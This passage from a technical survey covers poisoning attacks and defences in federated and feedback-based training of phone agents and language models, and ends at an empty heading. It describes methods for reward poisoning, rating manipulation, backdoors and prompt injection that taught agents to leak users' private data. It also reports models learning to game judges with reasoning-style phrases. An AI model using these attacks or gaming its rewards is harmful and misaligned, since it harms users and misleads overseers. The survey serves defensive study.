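In reinforcement learning, two honest phones can send exactly opposite updates. Suppose the assistants on both phones put the same items in the basket after the same taps. One user confirms the order, which gives a reward of 1, and the other discards it, which gives a reward of 0. If the reference level b is 0.5, the policy gradient multiplies the same direction by +0.5 on one phone and -0.5 on the other. A server that sees only the updates could mistake either phone for an attacker that has flipped the sign.

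Averaging over more attempts reduces this variation, but a household that orders groceries once a week has few attempts to average. The server also can't use a fixed standard for what a normal update looks like, because the policy and the trajectories it produces change every round.

Clients' environments differ too. *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) includes simulations in which agents must take opposing actions to do well. The devices of people who use a grocery app with an unusual "back" button may therefore send honest updates that look malicious. Fan and colleagues' guarantee assumes all clients face the same environment.

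Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, studied agents that keep a table of values for every state and action. Even in identical environments, chance determines how often each agent visits each state, so honest estimates can look quite different to the server. Their algorithm has each agent collect a large batch of experience and send one refined estimate, which the server combines with a trimmed mean. With N agents, T samples each and a malicious share ε, the error is at most about

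$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda NT}}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\lambda T}}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms, where λ is how often an agent meets the rarest combination of state and action. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid an error of the order of ε/√T. If a tenth of the agents are malicious, the two terms are equal at 100 agents. Beyond that, extra agents help little and only more experience per agent reduces the error much. Rare situations make both terms larger. If λ is one in a thousand, the error is about 32 times what it would be if λ were 1.

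### Corrupting what a device experiences

An attacker can poison an update by feeding the device false data, even if the training software is genuine and computes the update correctly. Ma, Rathi and Etesami (2023), in *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of someone who buys a device that takes part in training and feeds false signals to its sensors. On a phone, a fake shop could show the agent false prices or confirm orders the shop never received.

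In *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, a later version of this work, Ma, Etesami and Rathi altered only one client's rewards. The attacker estimates which changes would most harm the policy, keeps them within a budget and trains on the false rewards. The attacker needs no access to other clients' data. The budget limits the combined size of the changes, so a budget of 1 could lower the reward for each of 100 steps by 0.1. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, each successful step earns 1.

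With this small budget, plain averaging and a basic policy gradient, one malicious client could spoil a system of up to four clients in Cart Pole and in Hopper, a one-legged robot. The limit was three clients in two other tasks, so the attacker needed between a quarter and a third of the system. A similar share was still enough in Cart Pole with 100 clients. With a budget of 100, a single attacker could spoil a system of 100 clients. Ma and colleagues published the losses as learning curves, without exact figures.

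Clipping would probably weaken the large-budget attack, because very large false rewards mainly make the update longer. It would help less against the small-budget attack, where the update has an ordinary length.

Ma and colleagues also tried a defence in which the server tests each client's policy and gives more weight to those that earn more reward. It reduced the harm in simple tasks but failed on Half Cheetah, though the test was severe because one of only two clients was malicious. Ma and colleagues criticise FedPG-BR for requiring the server to access clients' environments, which could reveal private information, but their own defence also needs an environment in which to test policies. An operator could use its own accounts for both methods, but it would miss harm that appears only in situations that don't arise on those accounts.

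### Turning the combined update

Some earlier attacks tried to move the combined update as far as possible from its honest value. This may not harm the policy, because an update that is twice as long but points the same way still improves it. Fang and colleagues designed the *Normalized attack* to change the update's direction instead. The attacker adjusts first the direction and then the length of the malicious updates, to turn the combined update as far as possible from its honest direction after the server applies its aggregation rule.

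They tested it on Cart Pole and on Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft. The table also includes a simpler attack in which malicious clients act at random, tested on Inverted Pendulum, another balancing task. In every case, nine of the 30 clients were malicious.

| Task and combining rule | Attack | Reward without attack | Reward with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, FedPG-BR | Normalized, seeing every client's update | 500 | 101.4 |
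| Cart Pole, FedPG-BR | Normalized, seeing only the malicious clients' updates | 500 | 242.6 |
| Lunar Lander, median | Normalized, seeing every client's update | 219.3 | -33.3 |
| Inverted Pendulum, trimmed mean | Random actions | 1,000 (plain mean) | 152.7 |

The second row is the most realistic for FedPG-BR, because a malicious phone would not normally see other phones' updates. The policy still lost about half its reward. The attacker also had to know the server's combining rule, which an operator might keep secret.

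These results are consistent with Fan and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees that any malicious update FedPG-BR accepts is within 3σ of the true gradient. If the true gradient is shorter than 3σ, an update within that distance can point in the opposite direction, as -2.5 did in the example with σ = 2. Fan and colleagues had tested colluding attackers who knew the filter and aimed for its edge. These attackers did little damage, but the defence may still fail against a stronger attack.

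### Evidence from language models

Fang and colleagues tested poisoning on tiny policy networks with two hidden layers. Poisoning has also worked in experiments on language models, but most of these experiments trained the models on fixed text instead of by trial and error.

*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) found that when 20% of clients were malicious, an eight-billion-parameter model became significantly less safe and produced more harmful content. The malicious clients' adapter updates clustered separately from the honest ones, so filtering looks promising, but an attacker who knew about the filter could try to make its updates resemble honest ones, as the Normalized attack does.

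*FedLNS* (2026) compared rules for combining updates as the share of malicious devices rose from 0 to 40%. It measured *perplexity*, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Perplexity rose by 28% with the plain mean, 18% with the median, 36% with the trimmed mean and 48% with a limit on update length. The last two are standard defences, but they did worse than the plain mean, which has no defence. The paper's own filter, which looks for unusual patterns in the model's normalisation layers, held the rise to 3%. But perplexity was about 1,250 even without an attack, so the model could barely predict text. The rules may rank differently for a useful model.

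Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) attacked reinforcement learning directly in *Hail to the Thief*. In their system, participants train 1.5-billion-parameter models with GRPO and share written answers instead of updates. One of four participants was malicious and submitted correct answers that earned full reward but also contained unwanted content. GRPO gives every word in an answer the same credit, so the honest models learned the unwanted content along with the solution. Within about 40 training steps, nearly all of their answers included an irrelevant phrase chosen by the attacker. In other tests, the honest models learned a false equation about 90% of the time, and more than half of their programs loaded a software library chosen by the attacker.

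Checks on the shared answers stopped most of these attacks. One check looked for text that the current model was unlikely to write, and another used a judge model. Neither stopped correct answers that were needlessly long. A federated server can't make such checks because it never sees the text. A malicious phone could train on similar answers and return only the resulting update, though Blagoev and colleagues did not test this.

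An attack of this kind leaves the reward intact, so tests of task success would not detect it. For example, an assistant that always chose one producer's eggs could still complete every order. Robust aggregation may not detect it either. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) limits its defence to attacks that significantly bias the gradients, and a small bias towards one brand of eggs could fall below that threshold.

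### Policies that vote

Fang and colleagues' defence trains several policies instead of one. The server hashes each client's ID to assign the client to a fixed group, and each group trains its own policy with a robust rule. To choose an action, the agent runs every policy and takes the most common output. If actions are numbers, such as the force on a cart, the agent uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the outputs.

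A malicious client can corrupt only its own group's policy and so can change at most one vote. If the leading action x has v(x) votes and the runner-up y has v(y), the result is safe from up to

$$n'=\left\lfloor\frac{v(x)-v(y)-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

malicious clients. The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if a tie would go to y and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 15 groups vote 11 to 4 for asking the user before paying. Three malicious clients in different groups could narrow the vote to 8 to 7, and the agent would still ask, but four could make it 7 to 8, and the agent would pay without asking. If all four were in the same group, they could change only one vote. The protection also varies by decision. If the vote would otherwise be 8 to 7, a single malicious client may be enough to change the action.

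In tests with five groups, FedPG-BR kept its full reward of 500 in Cart Pole under the Normalized attack, and the defence still worked when 40% of clients were malicious. The theorem does not explain these results, because it guarantees that five groups are safe from at most two malicious clients, and the main tests had nine. The robust rule inside each group must have provided much of the protection, since groups that used the plain mean remained vulnerable. The experiments are still good evidence that the defence works against the attacks Fang and colleagues tried.

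### Thousands of fake devices

The voting guarantee depends on the number of malicious clients, not their share. Even if all 15 groups agree, the guarantee covers only seven malicious clients, whether the system has 100 phones or a million. To withstand 10,000 fake devices among a million, an operator would need at least 20,000 groups of about 50 phones each, all voting the same way.

Each group would also need to learn the task from its own experience. FedAgent's main experiments used nearly 27,000 attempts to train one policy. At that rate, each phone in a group of 50 would need to contribute about 540 attempts, or more than ten years of weekly grocery orders. Fifteen groups of about 67,000 phones each would have plenty of experience, but they would be safe from at most seven attackers.

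Voting is also slow with language models. The groups could share one fixed model and train separate adapters, which would save storage, but the phone would still have to run the model once for each adapter. At the speeds measured on a Xiaomi phone, reading one compressed screen takes 1.2 to 2 seconds, so fifteen policies would need 18 to 30 seconds to read it, plus time to write their proposals. Language models can also express the same action in different words, so the system would have to recognise that "1 litre oat milk" and "oat milk, 1 L" are the same vote.

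Rules such as FedPG-BR require the malicious share of clients to stay below half in each round, not just among all participants. If 30% of a large population is malicious and the server picks ten clients at random, at least half of the ten will be malicious in about 15% of rounds. With hundreds of clients per round, this almost never happens. FedAgent's two-client rounds are too small for any of these rules, because the median of two updates is their mean. If five of its 100 clients were malicious, about seven of its 70 rounds would include at least one of them.

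Selection isn't always random either. Google's earlier keyboard system favoured phones that were often idle, charging and on wifi. An attacker could keep fake devices in that state all day, so their share of the updates might be much larger than their share of the devices.

### Checking updates the server cannot see

All these robust rules compare individual updates, but secure aggregation gives the server only the total. In the opening example, the server would receive -101 and could not identify which client caused it. Even clipping becomes unreliable, because each phone has to clip its own update before masking it, and a malicious phone can skip that step.

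*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (2025) cites many proposals for combining the two protections, including ELSA, a form of secure aggregation designed for malicious participants. The main approaches stop different attacks. The sizes in the table assume an adapter with 10 million parameters and 6,500 clients per round, as many as Google's keyboard uses.

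| Approach | What it stops | What still gets through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that an update is within bounds | Oversized updates | Many small malicious updates | Each phone must prove a fact about 10 million hidden numbers |
| Robust rule inside trusted hardware | Whatever the rule stops | Attacks that defeat the rule | Trust in the chip, and about 260 GB of updates to compare |
| Secure aggregation in groups | A few malicious clients | Enough clients to spoil half the groups | Each user hides among fewer others |
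| Device attestation | Fake phones that exist only as software | Real phones under an attacker's control | Some honest users can't take part |

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a phone show that its hidden update is within the length limit without revealing the update. This restores the 0.98 in the opening example but does not stop 30 clients from each sending -1. Proving that the phone calculated the update correctly would take far more computation. For a three-billion-parameter model and eight attempts of 1,000 tokens, calculating the update takes roughly 100 trillion operations, about ten million times as many as squaring each number in the adapter to check the update's length. Even that proof would not show that the rewards were genuine.

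Trusted hardware could open the updates, run the median or FedPG-BR without the operator seeing them, and release only the result. A running total needs about 40 MB of memory because the program can discard each update after adding it, but FedPG-BR has to compare about 21 million pairs of updates, so it must keep all 260 GB of them available. The privacy risk is a greater drawback than the memory use, because anyone who breaks the hardware's protections can read every update, and researchers have already broken several such systems.

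Secure aggregation in groups needs no special hardware. The server learns the total for each group and takes the median of the group averages, a method statisticians call *median of means*. *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* (2026) adapts it to agents that keep tables of values. But one oversized update can spoil a whole group's average, so the method works only while most groups have no malicious client. For 1,000 clients assigned to groups at random, the shares of spoiled groups would be about:

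| Clients per group | If 1% of clients are malicious | If 5% are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Groups of ten could withstand 5% malicious clients, but each user would be hidden among only nine others. Attacks on language models can recover text from much larger mixtures, so a group of ten offers little privacy on its own. Groups of 100 hide users better but fail when only 1% of clients are malicious. Requiring clients to prove that their updates are within a length limit would help, because a malicious client could then shift its group's average only slightly.

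Fang and colleagues' voting defence also uses groups, but it does not fit well with secure aggregation. If the server sees only each group's total, it can only take the plain mean of that group's updates, the rule that remained vulnerable in their tests.

Device attestation checks phones before training starts. A chip in the phone signs a statement that the phone is genuine and is running the approved app, so an attacker can no longer create thousands of clients on one computer. Attestation also works when the server simply adds up the updates, so it combines well with proofs of each update's length. It may exclude people with old phones or modified software, and if the signature identifies the phone, the operator could link a user's contributions from different rounds.

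Attestation makes large attacks expensive, but not small ones. At $100 a phone, 10,000 clients would cost an attacker $1 million, while 300 would cost $30,000. An egg producer could install the genuine app on 300 phones, have the assistant shop for eggs, and confirm only the baskets that contain its own brand. Every phone would pass attestation, and every update would be correctly calculated from real orders.

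## Malicious users who only give feedback

The egg producer with 300 phones can influence training just by confirming or discarding baskets, without altering the training software. An attacker could use thumbs-up buttons or written replies in the same way, so anyone who can rate an assistant can train it a little. The danger to other people depends on how much that training changes the assistant's responses to requests other than the attacker's.

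### From one user's rating to another user's answer

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025; revised for a conference in 2026) studies an attacker who chooses the request and the rating but never writes the answer. The attacker words the request so that the model gives the wanted answer some of the time, then rates that answer up and the alternative down. The operator later trains on these ratings along with other users' ratings.

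The wanted answer should appear only some of the time because of how training responds to a rating. Suppose the model gives one of two answers, and gives the wanted one with probability p. The attacker can reward it only when it appears, and each reward raises its log-odds in proportion to 1 - p, the room left for improvement. The average push per request is therefore proportional to

$$p(1-p)$$

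This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. With Hillel and colleagues' requests, GPT-5 gave the wanted answer 43% of the time, and Zephyr, the seven-billion-parameter model in their main experiments, gave it 68% of the time.

They trained Zephyr with KTO, a method that learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by reducing

$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-\sigma\big(f\beta\,(r-z_0)\big)\big]$$

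Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and -1 for a thumbs-down, and r is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability when training began. The term z₀ measures how far the model has moved overall, β is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. No term depends on who gave the rating or why.

### What 200 ratings changed

In the main experiments, the attacker poisoned 200 of the 2,000 training examples, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The attacker tried to teach the model about imaginary things, false financial news, or a coding habit that switches off a security check. The table shows how often the trained model gave the attacker's answer.

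| What the attacker taught | Choosing between two answers | Answering freely |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional facts, through ratings only | 51–65% | No clear change |
| Fictional facts, writing the training examples directly | 97% | 93% |
| False financial news, through ratings only | 81% | No clear change |
| Insecure code, through ratings only | 53% | 60% |

Before training, the model chose the fictional fact 5% of the time. The 65% figure comes from requests that also included the question other users would ask. Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so an operator who checked only those scores would not have noticed the attack.

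The two-answer results make the attack look stronger than it is. A model with no preference between the two answers would pick the false one half the time, so 51% is weak evidence that it learned the fact. The news results started from a baseline of 34%, because the model already tended to guess about financial events. When the model answered freely, its answers reflected neither the fictional facts nor the news, even after training on 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned. When 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it gave the attacker's answer 16% of the time. The second row suggests that the attack was weak because what the model learned from the attacker's contrived requests mostly failed to carry over to ordinary questions, even though preference training can teach a new fact.

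The insecure code result is more worrying for agents. The model could already write both secure and insecure versions of the program, and the ratings only changed which one it tended to produce. Shifting which brand of eggs an agent buys would be the same kind of change.

The attack's effect also depends on the training method. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the model chose the fictional fact in about 11% of two-answer questions and gave it in 5% of free answers. These effects are much smaller than those with KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call them comparable.

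A single user would rarely supply a tenth of a large service's feedback, but the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share. In the news experiment, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones produced the false answer 73% of the time. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports the same pattern for other kinds of training data. Still, a service with ten million ratings would dilute those 100 examples a thousand times further than Hillel and colleagues did.

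Some operators also limit how directly ratings affect training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a production chat system, found models that predict thumbs-up ratings unsuitable as a direct reward. For example, users tended to press the button at the end of a conversation, so the models learned to give flattering goodbyes high scores. The developers used these predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers, which reduces an attacker's influence but doesn't remove it.

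### Annotators and data suppliers

Paid labellers of preference data have more control than ordinary users, and the companies that supply the data may also write the answers. *SAFER* (2025) summarises earlier work in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference pairs planted a *backdoor* in a model trained with DPO. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen *trigger*, such as a particular phrase.

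Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in pairs that contained the trigger. With DPO, swapping 2% of the pairs was enough to make a small model comply with harmful requests every time the trigger appeared. Swapping 5% had little effect when the developer instead trained a reward model on the pairs and then used it for reinforcement learning.

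That apparent safety disappeared when an attacker had also poisoned an earlier stage, in which the model learned from written examples. Poisoning about 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples planted a backdoor, but clean preference training then suppressed it almost completely. The backdoor returned when the attacker poisoned the preference data too. A likely reason is the factor p in p(1 - p). Reinforcement learning can't reward behaviour that the model never produces, and the first attack made the model capable of producing it. An operator who tests each stage separately would therefore underestimate the risk.

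Sanderson and colleagues left out GRPO, which they consider robust to poisoned preference data in their setting. That robustness would not protect an agent whose GRPO rewards come from users' reactions.

Annotators can also choose which labels to flip. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, calculate the cheapest choice for a reward model that scores answers by adding up weighted features. Let ζ₀ be the label changes in an attack that works, and let Φ hold the difference in features between the two answers in each pair. The cheapest attack solves

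$$\min_{\zeta}\ \lVert\zeta\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Phi\zeta=\Phi\zeta_0$$

while keeping every label within its valid range. Any ζ that meets the condition produces the same reward model. If there are many more pairs than features, many sets of flips meet it, and some may be much smaller than the original. More features leave the attacker less choice, so the small reward models that phones can train may be cheaper to corrupt than large ones.

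Even honest raters can produce poisoned data. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes an attack on image generators in which the attacker supplies pictures that look normal to people but the model represents as a different concept. Raters prefer these pictures to deliberately worse alternatives, and the model learns the hidden concept. Longer training does not necessarily remove the effect of poisoned data. *DPOison-VL* (2026) poisoned 8% of the preference data for a model that reads images and text. The attack took hold by the second training pass in two of three tasks and was still effective after five.

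*Best-of-Venom* (2024) found that attacks using poisoned feedback were weaker when the reward model and the policy were trained on separate data. A phone agent can't easily keep that data separate, because it learns from the same tasks it is rewarded for.

### Dishonest choices in federated training

In a federated system such as FedBis, an attacker could choose the worse answer each time, and the phone would train its selector on those choices. The closest test is in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), where malicious clients trained on refusals to discuss a chosen topic to make the combined model refuse too. Refusals rose with the share of malicious clients, though in one setting they stayed below 10% when a tenth of clients were malicious. Because those clients trained on written answers rather than ratings, the experiment is weak evidence of how many dishonest raters an attacker would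 need.

FedBiscuit might limit such an attack because it uses several selectors. It groups clients with similar choices, so attackers who all rate the same way would tend to end up together. If they made up 20% of clients and all joined one of three equal groups, they would be 60% of that group and could probably control its selector. The other two selectors could still outvote it, but they would also outvote an honest minority of the same size.

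### Web pages that supply false rewards

An agent that learns continuously also gets rewards from websites and tools, which outsiders may control. In Wang and colleagues' system, tool results affect the reward, so a dishonest shop could return errors when the agent sorted products by price and cheerful confirmations when it added the shop's own brand. The judge's input doesn't include the user's request, so it could not detect that the user had asked for the cheapest eggs. Text written to look like a correction might do more damage, because the agent would learn from it word by word.

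Wang and colleagues did not test such an attack, but related experiments show that parts of it can work. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes judges that rewarded nearly empty answers for opening with a phrase typical of careful reasoning. Models learned this trick on their own during training. Newer judges can be much harder to fool. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a judge with 27 billion parameters accepted one such phrase on only 1.5% of 471 problems. However, that judge had a reference answer for comparison, which a judge of grocery errands would not have.

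Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, planted instructions in web pages and tool results while a large model was collecting examples for a smaller one to imitate. The instructions told the agent to send the user's private details to an outside server. The large model sometimes obeyed, and its record of doing so became training data. When the smaller model later met the same instructions, training had made it much more likely to obey them:

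| Task | Poisoned share of examples | Obeyed before training | Obeyed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service with tools | 5% | 17% | 100% |
| Using websites | 2.3% | 41% | 92% |

The trained agent also completed more of its ordinary tasks than before, so an operator would have had reason to release it. Filtering the examples did not solve the problem. On the customer-service data, the most sensitive of four screening models caught 21% of the poisoned examples while flagging about half of the harmless ones. That would leave 158 poisoned examples, and in a related test 100 were enough for the attack to succeed 97% of the time.

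This was imitation rather than learning from live rewards, but Boisvert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on a model that had been backdoored with directly poisoned data. Three passes of GRPO on clean tasks raised the model's success rate on ordinary tasks from 35% to 45% but left the backdoor's success rate at almost 100%. The trigger never appeared in the clean tasks, so training never penalised the behaviour.

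Some agents learn by writing reusable instructions, called *skills*, based on their experience instead of changing their parameters. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack on these agents. The attacker only submits practice tasks with reference answers, and tries to make the agent write a harmful rule into its skills. A basic version of the attack worked on 29% of triggered tasks on average and failed completely in three of eight settings. Sometimes the agent never wrote the rule down, and sometimes it wrote the rule in a skill that it later did not open. The full method identifies which step failed and revises the tasks accordingly, which made the attack substantially more successful.

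Stored notes can be dangerous even for strong models if an attacker alters them. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) tampered with the saved state of OpenClaw, a personal agent, and the average success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 10% to 44%. Altered notes normally affect one user, but a system that pooled skills between devices could spread them to all its users.

An operator could base rewards on the user's reactions or payment records instead of website content. The agent would learn more slowly because it would lose feedback on individual steps.

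### Limits on each user, and who pays for them

Hillel and colleagues tested no defences, so the case for each of the following rests on reasoning or on evidence from other settings.

The simplest defence is to limit how many ratings each account can contribute. If an attack needs 200 ratings and the limit is five, the attacker needs 40 accounts. If device attestation ties each account to a separate phone, and phones cost $100 each, the attack would cost $4,000. That would deter a prankster but not a company that stands to profit from the attack, such as an egg producer.

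A limit on ratings per user also reduces the influence of honest people who give a lot of feedback because they have unusual needs. Suppose 100 of 10,000 users have coeliac disease and each rates 50 answers, mostly about gluten, while everyone else rates five. Those 100 users supply about 9% of all ratings, but a limit of five ratings per user would reduce their share to 1%.

Clipping each user's whole update, as differential privacy requires, has a similar effect. Differential privacy also puts a formal limit on poisoning, because an attacker with m accounts can make any result at most

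$$e^{m\varepsilon}$$

times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. With ten accounts, the factor is 2.7 if ε is 0.1 but 22,000 if ε is 1, so only very strict privacy gives useful protection. Clipping the rating itself achieves nothing, because a thumbs-up is already worth no more than any other.

An operator could also discard a rating when the user dictated the answer, for instance when the answer's text already appears in the request. This would catch the simplest form of the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*. In a federated system, the check would have to run on the phone. But it would also discard ratings from people who dictate for good reasons, such as asking for a corrected version of their own email. Users with unusual preferences have to dictate more often, because the assistant does not yet know what they want. Discarding all ratings would lose even more information, since *User Feedback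 Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that users' reactions contain information that judge models miss.

Requiring agreement between users gives stronger protection but is harder on minorities. Suppose the operator shows each answer to five randomly chosen users and accepts the majority's view. A group that makes up 5% of users, all rating the same way, would hold a majority on about one panel in 900. A group of 10% would hold one on fewer than one in 100. This limits attackers, but it equally limits legitimate minorities, such as people with coeliac disease. Agreement checks also need several ratings of the same answer, and usually only one person can judge an errand done for a household.

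Filters that look for suspicious raters can also remove honest people with minority opinions. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested common methods for removing spam from labelled data on subjective questions, and found that these filters could miss spammers because most had a spread of answers similar to that of good annotators. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. They see much of the inconsistency as noise, but a filter that changes this many results needs to be checked for whom it removes.

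*NUTMEG* (2025) tries to distinguish genuine disagreement from spam by looking for groups whose members consistently disagree with the majority. In simulations, it recovered most of the minority's true labels but was less accurate for the minority than for the majority. Accuracy for the minority fell by a further 4% on average as spam rose from 0 to 25%. Attackers can also fake consistency easily. If they used 300 phones to send feedback favoring one brand of eggs, those phones would look like a genuine group.

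Another approach limits how much any rating can matter, regardless of who gave it. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, remove the pairs whose answers differ most in their features, because flipping those labels would change the model most. When an attacker flipped the 30% of labels with the greatest effect, removing these pairs brought the model closer to one trained on clean data, reducing a measure of the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. Against a more targeted attack, it reduced the distance by only 9%. In smaller attacks, losing honest ratings could do more harm than the attack.

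Raters can distort a shared policy without malice, just by exaggerating to get their way. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) proves that one such person can ruin the result of an existing method by overstating a preference about something nobody else cares about. It also proves that, in the worst case, a rule that never rewards exaggeration can achieve only 1/k of the best possible total benefit for k raters. Such a rule must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options.

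Their practical alternative estimates each person's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature. With d features and n ratings per person, a person can gain from lying by at most about

$$\kappa\sqrt{d/n}$$

leaving out logarithms, where κ is smaller when the person's ratings cover a wider range of situations. If κ is 1 and there are ten features, the limit is 0.1 with 1,000 ratings but 0.45 with 50, about a year of weekly grocery orders. The bound on how far the policy falls short of the best one also contains a term that grows with k√(d/n), so with ten times as many people, each would need to give 100 times as many ratings to keep that term the same.

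The median also doesn't reflect how much people care. If 60 households don't mind whether the assistant checks for nuts and 40 have a child with a severe allergy, the median household doesn't mind. An operator could apply every rating in full to a personal adapter on the user's own phone and limit only the rating's effect on the shared policy. Households with an allergic child would then keep their preference, and an attacker would distort only their own assistant, but a new household with an allergy would have to teach its assistant to check for nuts from scratch.

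## Limiting harm while one device's agent explores

An agent exploring on someone's phone may order the wrong groceries, message the wrong person or delete a file by mistake. Agents can explore even when they aren't being trained. *MobileExplorer* (2026) describes an agent that works faster by trying out parts of the live phone interface while its model is still reasoning about the next step.

How much a mistake matters depends largely on whether anyone can undo it.

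| Action | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the wrong milk to the basket | Remove it | Nothing |
| Changing the saved delivery address | Change it back | An order sent to the wrong house |
| Deleting a photo | Restore it, if the app keeps deleted photos | Permanent loss |
| Placing an order | Cancel it or return the goods | Fees and wasted time |
| Sending a message | Delete it | Whatever the recipient has already read |

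Many actions are reversible only for a while, and only if someone notices.

Safety during training is also different from safety after it. In a simulator, only the finished policy can hurt anyone, so researchers often report only how safe that policy is. On a user's phone, the agent trains on real tasks, so its mistakes can do harm while it is still learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines safe reinforcement learning as obeying a safety rule both during and after training.

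### Putting a price on harm

A *constrained Markov decision process* gives each attempt a cost as well as a reward. For a grocery agent, the cost could be 1 for a purchase the user did not want and 0 otherwise. Training then looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

where J_R is the average reward per attempt, J_C is the average cost and d is the limit. If d is 0.01, at most 1% of errands may end in an unwanted purchase.

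The usual way to solve this is the multiplier method, which turns the limit into a price λ on each unit of cost. Training maximises J_R - λ(J_C - d), and after each round the price changes to

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha(\hat C-d)\big)$$

Here Ĉ is the average cost in that round and α sets how fast λ changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violations, which rises when the agent exceeds the limit and can fall when the agent is safely below it.

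The penalty weight λ takes time to rise, and users suffer the violations in the meantime. Suppose that skipping the confirmation question makes errands faster, which adds 0.1 to the average reward, but leads to an unwanted purchase on 5% of errands. Skipping raises the agent's penalized reward until λ reaches 2, when the average penalty of 0.05λ equals the 0.1 gain. If λ starts at 0, the step size α is 1 and the limit is 1% of errands, λ rises by 0.04 per round and takes 50 rounds to reach 2. With 1,000 errands per round, that is 2,500 unwanted purchases, when the limit allowed 500.

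Once the penalty passes 2, the agent asks every time and unwanted purchases drop to zero. The penalty then falls by 0.01 per round until skipping the question scores higher again, so the agent skips in about one round in five. The rate of unwanted purchases averages 1%, as intended, but in the rounds where the agent skips, it is five times the limit. A real policy also changes gradually, so it reacts late both when the penalty rises and when it falls. A larger α shortens the first phase but makes the later swings worse. The operator could start with a high penalty, but the agent would still have to cause some unwanted purchases to learn which actions lead to them.

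*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) concludes for this reason that the method may not suit problems where safety during training is crucial. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reduced the swings. The usual penalty weight, the Lagrange multiplier, reflects only how much the agent has exceeded its safety limit in total so far, so the paper added terms for the current excess and its rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that violations are still frequent with these terms, and that its own controller removes up to 74% of them.

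*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) instead restricts each update to nearby policies that should meet the limit, and bounds the worst violation. But the survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that multiplier methods met the limits more consistently in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. It adds that neither method guarantees that any single attempt will be safe. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that even a policy that meets the limit can act unsafely at particular steps, because the limit applies only to the total cost.

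*Learning When to Act* (2026) compared a safety penalty with a hard override on three small control tasks. When the researchers picked its best version, the learner with a penalty and a budget of 0.01 almost never broke the safety limit on a balancing cart, but it had violation rates of 7.95% on a pendulum and 35.40% on a simulated quadrotor. The final versions on those last two tasks had rates of 43% and 59%. The learner with an override had no violations, because a separate check replaced every action it predicted would cause one.

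The best recent result with language models comes from *Safety as a Budget* (2026), which added a harm limit to GRPO for models that read images and text. The trained models' harm rate on new test questions was 4.8%, compared with 8.9% after ordinary GRPO. A simpler version of the method failed, partly because its penalty for harm depends on a scoring model's estimate of the harm rate. If the limit is 5%, the true rate is 9% and the estimate is 3%, the penalty falls when it should rise.

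The second reason is that GRPO divides each group's scores by their spread, which can cancel out the size of the harm penalty, λ. Suppose four attempts all complete the task, and one also causes harm. Their scores are 1, 1, 1 and 1 - λ. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the spread, the harmful attempt scores about -1.7 whether λ is 1 or 100. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot policies, avoids this by normalising reward and harm separately and applying λ afterwards.

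The 4.8% figure describes the finished models' answers, so it doesn't show how much harm a phone agent would do while learning to stay within a limit.

### Blocking forbidden actions

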